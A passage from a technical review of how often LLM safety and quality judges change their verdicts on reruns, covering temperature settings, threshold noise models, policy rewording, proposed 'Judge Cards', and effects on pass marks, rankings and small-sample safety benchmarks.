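The rate of one or two in seven (14–29%) comes from a tiny set of borderline items, so it does not estimate the flip rate of a whole safety evaluation. If such items made up 5% of an evaluation and flipped at the same rate, about 1% of all its items would be unstable at the strictest setting. The experiment does show that greedy decoding does not guarantee the same verdict on a rerun.

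Evaluators can easily leave the temperature unset. Larsen ran the main judge at temperature zero, but the second judge, which checked the main judge's labels, ran at the provider's default of 1.0 because Larsen set no temperature for it.

Testers cannot set the temperature on some newer models. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped the setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, warns that Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top_p and top_k, so a tester who sets the temperature to zero there may not notice that it has no effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini returns an error for any temperature other than the default of 1, according to a user who quotes the error in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is off, according to a table that users compiled in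 *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant provide a better estimate of how often safety verdicts flip at temperature zero, because they did not select borderline items. Their eleven judges compared 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about topics like self-harm and misinformation, and chose the safer answer or called a tie. On a rerun, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%. The other eight judges changed 1.6% or less. The flips mostly cancelled out, so no judge's overall win rates moved by more than 0.6 points.

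Larsen's main judge flipped on at most 3.61% of identical answers, which is in the same range. One judge, Mixtral 8x7B, changed no votes even though it is a mixture of experts, so that design alone does not make a judge unstable. All eleven judges date from 2024 or earlier, and these rates may be too low for current models that always reason and sample.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also argue that a flip at temperature zero may not be a fault. Rounding noise is so small, they reason, that it can change a verdict only if the judge rated the two answers about equally safe, so a flip is a crude signal that the comparison was close. This argument is convincing for a judge that gives its verdict immediately. If the judge writes a long chain of reasoning first, the flip might instead come from a near-tie between two words that had little to do with safety.

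Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) use "self-consistency" in a different sense in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They gave six judges answers in English and in five machine translations, as well as paraphrases, and measured how often each judge's verdict stayed the same. They did not rerun judges on identical text. They conclude that judges are more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

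That conclusion depends on the measure. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts agreed across languages 80% of the time for regulated advice and 94% for violence. But four of the six judges had higher raw agreement on regulated advice than on violence, because they called nearly every answer safe. GPT-4o-mini reached 100% this way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict. All five judges with an alpha value in both categories scored higher on violence. Raw agreement is a better guide to how many verdicts would change, but alpha is better for telling whether a judge can distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

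All six judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of these changes would probably have happened without translation. Weng and colleagues would have subtracted those changes.

### Reruns of quality judges

Researchers have rerun judges more often on general quality tasks, such as choosing the better of two chatbot answers, than on safety tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. These rates do not transfer directly to safety evaluations, where many answers are plain refusals and easy to grade.

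Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran the most repeats per item. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of answers to 29 tasks, with 50 trials per pair at temperature 1. To make the test hard, Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality (averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10). On average, 13.6% of trials went against the majority verdict. Every trial gave the same result for about a third of the tasks, but for 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth of trials went against the majority.

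Yagubyan calls that 13.6% the flip rate and concludes that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. The true figure is higher because the first run may itself have given the minority verdict. Ignoring ties, if an average of 13.6% of a task's runs give the minority verdict, between 14% and 24% of pairs of runs disagree, depending on how evenly the instability is spread across tasks.

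At temperature zero, the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to effects such as batching, but answer order may also have contributed, because it was randomized in each trial and the judge did not always receive the same text. A judge that always chose the first answer would split about 50–50 even if it were deterministic, and one task did reach 50% at temperature zero. Both judges showed a significant preference for one position on most tasks. The experiment therefore overstates how much a judge varies on identical input.

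Yagubyan also measured how many trials a majority vote needs. Averaged over easy and hard tasks, a single trial matched the verdict of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90%, and 11 trials 95%. On the 15 tasks where at least 10% of trials went against the majority, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

Simple probability explains why the average is a poor guide for borderline items. If runs are independent, a majority vote has a 95% chance of finding the judge's more common verdict after this many runs:

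| Share of runs that give the more common verdict | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 75% | 9 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

If the judge is split exactly 50–50, there is no more common verdict to find, and extra runs will not help.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each. When the judges chose between two chatbots' answers, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. On average, two of its runs therefore disagreed on 26–39% of cases, depending on how many cases received all three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie).

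They also had the judges check whether summaries were faithful to the original articles, a yes-or-no task that more closely resembles a safety verdict. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. With only two possible verdicts, those values correspond to flip rates of at most about 34%, 19% and 11%.

### What a deterministic judge leaves undecided

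A team that runs its own judge can make reruns identical by using batch-invariant software and keeping the hardware and program versions fixed. Another team with the same set-up can then check a published result exactly, and if two versions of a tested model write the same answer, the judge will give both the same verdict.

But a verdict that never changes can still be arbitrary. Suppose a judge calls the lock answer unsafe in 55% of runs at temperature 1. With a fixed seed, it returns the same verdict every time, so the flip rate is zero. If the team had picked a different seed, the verdict would have had a 45% chance of being "safe", and the team cannot tell this from the output.

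Greedy decoding avoids the choice of seed, but the judge's output still depends on other settings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists the processor model, the driver version and library updates among the things that can change a model's output. Prompt wording can also change the verdict. When Yagubyan replaced the judge's instructions with an equivalent version, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. On a borderline item, the verdict can therefore depend on settings that a team has no particular reason to prefer over the alternatives.

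Greedy decoding also does not reliably produce the verdict that the judge would give most often over repeated samples. It does so when the judge writes only a verdict, because the most likely token is also the one sampled most often. But when a judge reasons first, greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and the resulting reasoning can end in a verdict that most sampled responses do not reach.

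Haldar and Hockenmaier's accuracy figures for the summary task fit this account:

| Judge | Average single run at normal sampling | Greedy decoding | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The measured losses are too small to support the paper's conclusion that switching off sampling hurts accuracy, since none is larger than the standard deviation between single runs. Greedy decoding, which switches off sampling, did about as well as a single run with sampling, and a majority vote did better than either.

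Researchers disagree about whether determinism is worth pursuing. Thinking Machines Lab calls it defeatism to accept numerical differences just because language models are already random. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference and for keeping the variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars if a team has the resources, and single precision if it can do only one greedy run.

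A team can make a judge's verdicts reproducible and still show how much they vary. It can publish 20 seeds in advance and run the judge once with each, using deterministic software at temperature 1. Anyone with the same set-up can then reproduce all 20 verdicts on the lock answer and see that they split 11 to 9.

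## Which cases flip

A plain refusal gets the same verdict in almost every run, while verdicts on the lock answer may split 11 to 9. Most of the difference comes from how far each item's score is from the threshold relative to how much that score varies between runs.

### Why flips gather near the threshold

Suppose that an item's score in any one run is its mean score m plus random noise, and that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The item is unsafe if its score exceeds the threshold t. The share of runs that call it unsafe is then

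p = Φ((m − t) ÷ s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which falls quickly as the mean moves away from the threshold:

| Distance from mean score to threshold | Runs that give the rarer verdict | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| s | 16% | 27% |
| 2s | 2.3% | 4% |
| 3s | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The same arithmetic covers retraining and, if one imagines an underlying score that the judge never reports, a judge that prints only a verdict.

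To get the flip rate of a whole evaluation, note that two runs disagree on an item exactly when the threshold falls between its two scores. Two random draws from the same bell curve are on average 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, apart. If the items' mean scores are spread evenly near the threshold with density f, then

flip rate ≈ 1.13 × s × f

The density f is the share of items per unit of score, so f = 0.5 means a band 0.1 wide contains 5% of the items. With s = 0.05 and f = 0.5, the flip rate is 2.8%. About 73% of those flips come from items within one s of the threshold, and 97% come from the 10% of items within two s.

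Averaging the scores of four independent runs would halve the noise, and so halve the flip rate. It would not help an item whose mean lies exactly on the threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves the equivalent result for factories, which approve a production process if a quality index, estimated from a sample of parts, reaches a fixed value such as 1.33. The band of doubtful processes narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of parts measured. But a process whose true index is exactly 1.33 still passes about half the time, however many parts the factory measures.

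Pushing scores toward 0 and 1 doesn't reduce flips either. If a developer stretches the scale around 0.5 so that half as many items lie close to 0.5, the noise there doubles, and s × f stays the same. An overconfident classifier with few scores near 0.5 may therefore flip as often as one with many.

For a frozen classifier, s is zero apart from rounding. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers for tasks such as recognising a review's sentiment. Repeating a run under identical conditions reproduced every score exactly. They also prove a limit implying that, with two labels and a threshold of 0.5, a verdict can change only if the score moves by at least its margin. When they changed only the batch size, scores in single precision moved by less than 0.00001, and no label changed in 226,104 comparisons. In bfloat16, a less precise number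 format, one probability moved by 56.7 percentage points. A score of 0.52 can therefore be stable on one set-up and unstable on another.

### Testing the model on reruns

The most direct test judged the quality of chatbot answers rather than their safety. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 compared each pair in both orders, each time choosing one of five labels that ranged from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke converted the labels to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for one model, a negative average as a win for the other, and zero as a tie.

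In October 2026, Yorke ran this set-up three times in one day, at temperature zero and on a fixed version of the judge. On average, 21.2% of outcomes differed between two runs. To see which ones, Yorke took each prompt's margin (the distance of its average from zero) from the third run and counted changes between the other two:

| Margin in the third run | Outcomes that changed between the other two |
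|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Verdicts on close prompts changed about eight times as often as those on decisive ones, as the model predicts, but the rate fell with margin more slowly than it would if the noise followed a bell curve. Bell-curve noise just large enough to change 43% of the tied prompts should change only about 3% of those with a margin of 1, even allowing for noise in the margin itself, and almost none at the top of the scale. This comparison is approximate because a tied prompt can become a win for either model, so its verdict can cross either of two thresholds rather than just one.

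The extra flips probably occur because a reasoning judge's score can jump. If GPT-4.1 switches from slightly preferring one answer to slightly preferring the other in only one of the two orders, the average moves by a full point. A change early in its reasoning could cause that switch. The model therefore predicts well where most flips occur, but testers should not rely on it to rule out flips at large margins.

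Yorke also tested versions of the instructions that asked for only the label. With these, 2.0–7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 17.7–21.2% for the versions that asked for reasoning first. Under the original judging criteria, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. More prompts at zero should have meant more flips if the noise had stayed the same, so the noise must have fallen sharply. Leaving out the reasoning may not fully explain the drop, because the label-only version of those criteria also left out the instructions to write a model answer and look for mistakes.

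The steadier judge also changed the outcome on 41.6% of prompts compared with the original set-up, mostly by turning wins into ties. Yorke had no correct answers to check the verdicts against for nearly all of the prompts, so the experiment cannot show which set-up was more accurate.

Few of the verdicts that changed on reruns switched from one model to the other. With the original instructions, these reversals occurred on 2.0% of prompts, and about nine in ten changes were into or out of a tie. In the label-only versions, reversals occurred on at most 0.4% of prompts.

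Yorke deliberately chose two almost evenly matched models, which puts many prompts near zero and makes f high. Yorke also notes that the rate for a judge that classifies single answers would need to be measured separately.

### The same pattern in other judges

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, again on the quality of chatbot answers. When the judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and benchmark. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons changed at least once in ten runs. Two runs disagreed on those comparisons 39.6% of the time.

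The noise model predicts that last figure whatever the values of s and f. A comparison's verdict changes at least once in ten runs if the threshold lies between the lowest and highest of its ten scores, which are on average 3.08s apart. Any two runs disagree if the threshold lies between their scores, which are on average 1.13s apart. Among comparisons that ever change, two runs should therefore disagree 1.13 ÷ 3.08 = 37% of the time. Ayyagari's figures range from 34% to 40% across judges and benchmarks, even though the noisiest judge flipped about 40 times as often as the steadiest.

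The figure would be 50% if the unstable comparisons were all coin tosses, and 20% if each had only one run out of ten that disagreed with the rest. The results therefore suggest a continuous spread of items around the threshold, from nearly settled to evenly split. The fit is not exact, since 26% of Gemini's unstable Arena-Hard comparisons had a single run that disagreed, while the model predicts 35%. Ayyagari also treats instability as the sign of a close call, so unlike Yorke's experiment, this one has no separate measure of the margin.

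A judge's confidence can identify fragile verdicts even when none change on reruns. The judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) changed no decision in 96 repeated requests. But when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 46% of the pairs where its confidence had been below 0.6, and on only 3 of the 1,293 where its confidence had been 0.9 or higher. Reversing the order is a bigger change than a rerun, but the verdicts that flipped were again mostly close ones.

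### Flips that come from a changed input

In the model, the input stays the same and only the noise varies. Changing the input can move the mean score, sometimes by enough to flip a confident verdict.

Kasa and colleagues found that labels can change because of padding, the blank tokens that software usually adds to shorter texts so that it can process several texts together at the same length. Most testers would never notice this. In the classifiers built on GPT-2, the padding came before the text and was included in the position numbering, so extra padding changed every real word's position number. Labels changed in about one in five comparisons with these classifiers, across a wide range of confidence, while rounding changes affected only near-ties. A confident verdict that flips is therefore a reason to check whether both runs received the same input.

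Weng and colleagues tested how rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning affects judges' verdicts. The judges read records of AI agents at work and decided whether each agent had broken a six-point safety policy. The rewordings switched between active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and risk threshold.

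On plain reruns at temperature zero, between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts flipped. The extra flips after rewording are those above each judge's rerun rate:

| Judge | Flips on a plain rerun | Extra flips after rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 |

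These averages combine all three types of rewording. The paper's headline figure of up to 9.1 extra points is DeepSeek's result when exceptions were moved to the front. The detailed results include a larger effect of 10.4 points for Gemini after changes in syntax.

Claude Haiku and Gemini rarely changed their verdicts on reruns but were sensitive to wording, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. In one case, an agent had republished health information from a public website. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek rated the record safe in all three reruns. After the prompt was reworded with synonyms, DeepSeek rated the same record unsafe, citing the website's copyright notice. Rerunning the original prompt would probably never have revealed this change.

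The rate at which a judge's verdicts flip on a rerun depends on the policy and the date. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment later, Claude Haiku's rate rose from 0.7% to 2.3% and Gemini's from 1.1% to 4.8%. Under a second safety policy, Claude Haiku's rate was 7.6%. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4 mini had the fewest extra flips from rewording under the first policy and the most under the second, so a tester can't assume that a judge that is stable under one policy will be stable under another.

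### The Judge Card

Weng and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a "Judge Card" with their results. The card lists the judge's exact version, the policy, the test items, the date, the temperature and how the evaluators extracted verdicts from the judge's text. It also gives the flip rate on plain reruns, the extra flips from equivalent rewording and the number of unreadable outputs.

A judge that ignored the policy would pass the rewording test perfectly, so the researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The card reports that between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and that all but one of those changes were from unsafe to safe.

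A single number, the Policy Invariance Score, summarises the card:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U)

Here E is the extra flip rate from equivalent rewording, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of flips from the strict to the lenient policy that go in the expected direction. U is the share of all flips under reworded policies that involve a clear case and an equivalent rewording. Scores below zero also count as zero. For GPT-5.6 Sol, E is 0, D is 1 and U is 0.31, so the score is about 0.54, which the researchers class as "fragile".

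The individual entries on the card are more useful than this score. The formula leaves out the plain rerun rate, and GPT-5.4 mini got the best score, 0.70, despite having the highest plain rerun rate. U is also a share of flips, not of verdicts, so a judge that flipped only twice in the whole test, once on a clear case, could have a U of 0.5 and a score of 0.25, in the lowest band. The researchers chose the weights and the factor of 5, and acknowledge that no one has yet checked the weights against the practical consequences of each failure.

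### Ambiguity and instability

Across the four smaller judges, 18% to 43% of flips (U) occurred on cases that Weng and colleagues consider clear. These percentages include flips that would have happened on a plain rerun, so they do not isolate the effect of wording. GPT-5.6 Sol had a U of 31% even though it had no extra flips from rewording.

The mix of test items also affects U. Three of the five types of rewording in the total preserved the meaning. Half of GPT-5.4 mini's test items with ambiguity labels were clear, so if flips were unrelated to ambiguity, U would be about 3/5 × 1/2 = 30%. It was 18%, which suggests that this judge's flips were concentrated on ambiguous cases. DeepSeek's flips show no such concentration: two-thirds of its items were clear, which gives an expected U of 40%, close to the actual 43%. Only about 10% of the items in the source benchmark are ambiguous, so clear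 cases would probably make up a larger share of flips in ordinary use.

Some of the "clear" cases may not be clear. The benchmark labels each record once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one, and Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels match. Several people applying the same rubric might still disagree about it. Weng and colleagues also treat 43% as an upper bound, because moving an exception to the front might change a policy's emphasis. Without that type of rewording, the range is 15–34%.

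Even with these reservations, clear cases do flip. The retrained toxicity classifiers also disagreed on some texts that every human rater had labelled the same way. This is consistent with the noise model, in which flips depend on how close the judge's score is to its threshold. A judge may score a case near the threshold even when people find it obvious. The judges in this experiment returned no scores, so there is no way to check whether this happened with the clear cases that flipped.

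Ambiguity, which concerns people, and instability, which concerns the judge, can occur in all four combinations:

| | Stable verdict | Unstable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear case** | The tested model flatly refuses the lock request, and every reader and every run calls the answer safe. | A judge prefers a program that fails its tests in one run and the program that passes them in another. |
| **Ambiguous case** | A frozen classifier gives the lock answer 0.52 every time, so the verdict is always unsafe. | A judge that reasons first splits 11 to 9 on the lock answer. |

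The example of the two programs comes from Yorke. One model's program passed all three worked examples in the prompt, and the other's failed all three. In May 2026, the judge recorded a decisive win for the failing program. In August, the same set-up produced the opposite verdict. The provider may have updated the judge in between, so the second run may not have been a pure rerun, but anyone who ran the two programs could see which was better.

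A tester can use reruns to find which column of the table an item belongs in, but not which row, because, as Yorke acknowledges, an ambiguous prompt and an unreliable judge would produce the same pattern of changes. Finding the row requires several human raters.

The remedy depends on the kind of case. If a judge usually gets a clear case right but sometimes flips, a majority vote over several runs will help. For the lock answer, a vote would only show which verdict the judge gives more often. The testers would still have to decide whether mentioning a tension wrench counts as specific help, and write their decision into the rubric. If they look for doubtful items only by rerunning the evaluation, they will miss an answer that scores 0.52 every time.

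## What flipped verdicts do to reported results

A safety evaluation usually reports a single number, such as the share of answers the judge called unsafe. The effect of flipped verdicts on that number depends on how many items it averages over. Whether they change the conclusion also depends on the rule that turns the number into a pass or fail.

### When flips cancel

Let pᵢ be the share of runs that call item i unsafe. In any one run, the item adds 1 to the count of unsafe answers with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If items flip independently, their variances add up. Over repeated runs, the unsafe rate for n items (or the pass rate, which is one minus it) then has a standard deviation of

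√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ÷ n

Suppose that 50 of 500 answers are maximally doubtful (p = 0.5) and the other 450 never flip. The variances sum to 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, so the standard deviation is about 3.5 answers, or 0.7 percentage points. About 25 verdicts change between two runs, but roughly half change in each direction, so the rate seldom moves by more than one or two percentage points.

With 20 answers, 5 of which have p = 0.5, the sum is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 5.6 points. This is eight times as large as in the previous example, mostly because the test is smaller. Having 1/25 as many items multiplies the standard deviation by 5, and the higher share of doubtful answers multiplies it by another 1.6.

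Testers rarely know each pᵢ, but they can use the flip rate F instead. Two runs disagree on an item with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all items equals nF/2, and the standard deviation of one run's rate is √(F ÷ 2n). The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √(F ÷ n). In the 500-answer example, F is 5% and the difference is typically about 1 point.

All of this assumes that verdicts flip independently. Jordan's retrained image classifiers came close to meeting that assumption, since whether a classifier got one hard image right had almost no bearing on whether it got another right. But if a retrained classifier scores everything slightly higher, or a provider updates the judge, many verdicts can change in the same direction. If all 25 flips in the example went from safe to unsafe, the rate would rise by 5 points. A change several times larger than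 √(F ÷ n) therefore suggests a common cause rather than chance.

Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so a steady average is weak evidence of steady verdicts. Yorke's overall score moved by only about one point on a rerun that changed 21.2% of outcomes. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, had its judge score the same outputs three times. The average scores barely changed, and the paper concludes that the judge is highly consistent. This supports relying on the averages, but they would have been nearly as steady even if a fair number of individual scores had changed.

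### Small tests, pass marks and single failures

Flipped verdicts are less likely to cancel out in small tests. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests whether AI agents fall for a simulated con artist. It repeated part of the benchmark three times with three models, and the standard deviation of the attack success rate reached 11.5 points. The reported rates are consistent with subsets of ten and six tasks, where one flipped verdict changes the rate by 10 or 17 points. If tasks vary independently, the same variation per task would give a standard deviation of about 2 points over the full 320 tasks.

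Large evaluations often report separate results for small groups of prompts. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark has 24 prompts for each kind of hazard, so three answers with p = 0.5 are enough to give a hazard's result a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points.

A pass mark turns a model's overall rate into a pass or fail, just as a threshold turns a single item's score into a verdict. Two runs are therefore most likely to give opposite results when the model's expected rate is close to the pass mark. In the 500-answer example with a limit of 10% unsafe, about one in four pairs of runs would conflict for a model with an expected rate of 9.3%, but almost none would for a model at 8%.

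Strict pass marks can make even rare flips matter. *AILuminate* (2025), another MLCommons benchmark, gives its top grade, "Excellent", only if at most 0.1% of a model's responses are judged unsafe. For a hypothetical model with 10,000 responses, the limit is ten. Suppose five responses are judged unsafe in every run, ten more are judged unsafe with probability 0.5, and the rest are always judged safe. The flip rate is only 0.05%, yet the model earns the top grade in 62% of runs, and two runs give different grades 47% of the time. The benchmark's lower grades depend on comparison with a reference model. "Very Good", for example, requires no more than half the reference model's unsafe rate, so flips in the reference model's verdicts could also change other models' grades.

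Under some rules, a model fails if it gets a single unsafe verdict. Suppose a test has ten items and the judge independently calls each one unsafe in 10% of runs. The model passes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Two runs then disagree on the overall outcome with probability 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 45%, although the flip rate for each item is only 18%.

Flips cannot cancel under this rule, because one item turning safe does not make up for another turning unsafe. Adding items does not help either. If the judge calls each of 100 items unsafe in 1% of runs, the model passes 37% of the time, and two runs disagree about as often as before.

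Jailbreak researchers similarly count an attack on a prompt as successful if any of many attempts gets an unsafe verdict. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 attempts. A false alarm is almost certain after 10,000 attempts, the most that *A Coin Flip for Safety* allowed for the Best-of-N attack.

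Other uses of verdicts involve no averaging. A developer might compare this week's list of failed prompts with last week's to see what an update broke. With 500 prompts and a flip rate of 5%, about 25 verdicts would change even if the update did nothing, and about 12 would look like new failures. Yorke suggests that flips could also matter when developers use single verdicts as training labels or to select responses for safety review, but did not test either.

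### Rankings under repeated judging

Ayyagari's four judges, whose flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, each ranked the same ten models ten times. The results show how flips affect a published ranking, though these rankings measured answer quality rather than safety.

With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. No judge ever changed its mind about which model came first or whether a model beat the baseline overall. But on the benchmark Arena-Hard, some judges did change which models made the top three or top five:

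| Judge | Flip rate | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs of runs with a different top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 0% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0% | 36–56% |

The ranges depend on how one breaks exact ties. The flip rate does not explain the pattern on this benchmark, although Ayyagari describes the Sonnet judges as the noisier ones. Gemini flipped more often than Sonnet 4.6 and almost as often as Sonnet 4.5, yet its top groups never changed. Haiku hardly ever flipped, but it had two models nearly tied for fifth place, so a few flips were enough to swap them. The gap between the models on either side of a cut-off matters at least as much as the judge's flip rate.

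The standard deviation formula can be used to estimate when such a gap is too small to be reliable. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick beat the baseline on 39.6% of 805 prompts and Llama 3.3 70B on 39.3%. Gemini's flip rate there was 5.3%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for each model and 0.8 for the gap between them. A lead of 0.3 points should therefore disappear in roughly a third of runs. With Gemini as the judge, the order reversed in four runs out of ten.

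Reruns use the same prompts, and a different set might have produced a different ranking. To estimate this effect, Ayyagari repeatedly drew new sets of prompts from the benchmark, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all. In Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models kept their order in fewer than 95% of these draws. Three pairs fell below 95% when only the judge's runs varied, and six did when both the runs and the prompts varied.

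In each of the seven combinations of judge and benchmark in this analysis, variation in the judge's verdicts added at most one uncertain pair of models to those already uncertain because of the choice of prompts. The rankings would have been almost as imprecise with a perfectly repeatable judge. The exact counts depend on how closely matched the ten models are.

The relation between the two sources of uncertainty is a standard one, which Wang (2025) applies to language models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*:

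total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

In the 500-answer example, suppose that 25 of the stable answers are always unsafe, so that the expected unsafe rate is 10%. The standard deviation of the result is then:

| What changes between tests | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Only the judge's run | 0.7 points |
| The prompts, with many judge runs averaged for each | 1.1 points |
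| The prompts, with one judge run for each | 1.3 points |

Averaging many runs reduces the total variation from 1.3 points to 1.1, and more runs cannot reduce it further. Fixing the judge's seed does not reduce it, because the verdicts on doubtful answers are still arbitrary. Adding prompts reduces both kinds of variation.

If testers care only about these 500 prompts, 0.7 is the right figure. Usually they want to know how the model would handle similar requests from real users, so the uncertainty from the choice of prompts matters too.

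Wang also compared pairs of models on the same questions across many benchmarks, and found that the variation within questions was usually larger than the variation between questions. Wang's experiment varied something different from Ayyagari's, so their findings can differ without contradicting each other. Ayyagari stored each model's answers and reran only the judge, while in Wang's data the tested models wrote new answers, which can change a result far more.

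### When the tested model changes its answer

Testers who repeat a whole safety evaluation usually generate new answers, so some verdicts change because the model refused the first time and complied the second. The four small models Larsen tested did this even at a fixed temperature. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts got more than one label across five seeds at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.

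Larsen then calculated how often a single answer would mislead a tester. He treated the most common label among a prompt's 20 answers as correct and found that a randomly chosen answer had a different label 7.6% of the time. Those 20 answers came from four temperatures, which few evaluations would mix. With five answers per prompt, all at the same temperature, the rate was 2.3% at temperature 0 and 5.8% at temperature 1. These estimates are somewhat low because the chosen answer is also one of the five that determine the correct label. All four models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to larger models.

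Many of the changes involved a middle category. The judge could label an answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and 24.9% of prompts got more than one label. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, that share fell to 17.8%. Merging partial compliance with refusal instead reduced the share to 11.4%.

The unstable prompts were also unevenly spread across topics. For 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were this unstable. A result for copyright alone would therefore be much less repeatable than the overall rate.

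Treating a prompt's most common label as the correct one is questionable for safety. If a model refuses to explain how to commit a burglary in 12 of 20 attempts and helps in the other 8, its most common label is "refusal", but a user who keeps asking will soon get help. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one fully compliant answer. For half of them, a user would need no more than about two attempts on average to get one. For such prompts, the share of answers that comply is more informative than any single label.

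To find out how much of the variation comes from the judge, testers can store the answers and run the judge on them again. Let J be the flip rate when only the judge runs again, and T the flip rate when the tested model also writes a new answer. For a given prompt, let q be the share of judge runs that call a particular answer unsafe. Then

T − J = 2 × (variance of q across the model's answers to that prompt)

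The variance cannot be negative, so T is always at least as large as J. The difference is the part of T that comes from the tested model. The same holds after averaging over prompts.

Suppose the tested model refuses the lock request half the time, and the judge always calls the refusal safe. The other half of the time, the model writes the lock answer, which the judge calls unsafe in 55% of runs. Repeating the whole process changes the verdict about 40% of the time, while rerunning only the judge changes it about 25% of the time. The judge accounts for about 25 of the 40 points, and the model's changing answers account for the other 15. To measure both, a tester needs two sets of answers and must run the judge twice on at least one of them.

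J is zero in the test with the simulated con artist because whether an attack succeeded follows directly from the agent's recorded actions. All the variation came from the conversation, where the simulated attacker chose different words each time.

Larsen estimated the judge's share of the instability less directly, by discarding every answer that two judges had labelled differently. This reduced the proportion of prompts with more than one label from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen treats the 9.3-point drop as the most the judge could have contributed, and concludes that at least two-thirds of the instability came from the tested models. The judge could have contributed more, because two judges can make the same mistake on a borderline answer. But the main judge rarely changed its label on identical text, which also suggests that the models caused most of the changes.

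### Errors that every rerun repeats

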